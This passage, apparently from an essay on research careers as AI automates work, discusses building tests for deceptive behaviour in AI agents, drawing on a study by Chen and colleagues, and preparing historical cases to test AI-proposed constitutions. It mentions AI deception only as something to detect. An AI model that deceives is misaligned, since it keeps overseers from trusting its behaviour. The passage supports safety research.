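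The technical team in the earlier example wants the researcher to build tests for deceptive behaviour. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study relied on people to build the tests, so cheap AI labour could make hers more valuable. If the team wanted her to invent training methods for faults that already had good tests, an agent might soon do most of the job for a few dollars an hour. Her advantage in building tests may not last, though, since Chen and colleagues propose developing software that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test.

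At the small group, she could choose work that will still be useful if AI does most of the theorising later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people collect specialist data and define questions well so that AI can help sooner, since even a few months could matter in a fast transition. She could collect cases in which rulers stopped depending on their citizens' labour or taxes, record which institutions survived, and ask political scientists who disagree what any proposal would have to explain. When an AI system later offers a plausible constitution for an economy without human workers, people could test it against those cases. If the AI is poor at political theory, she can test her own proposals against the same cases.
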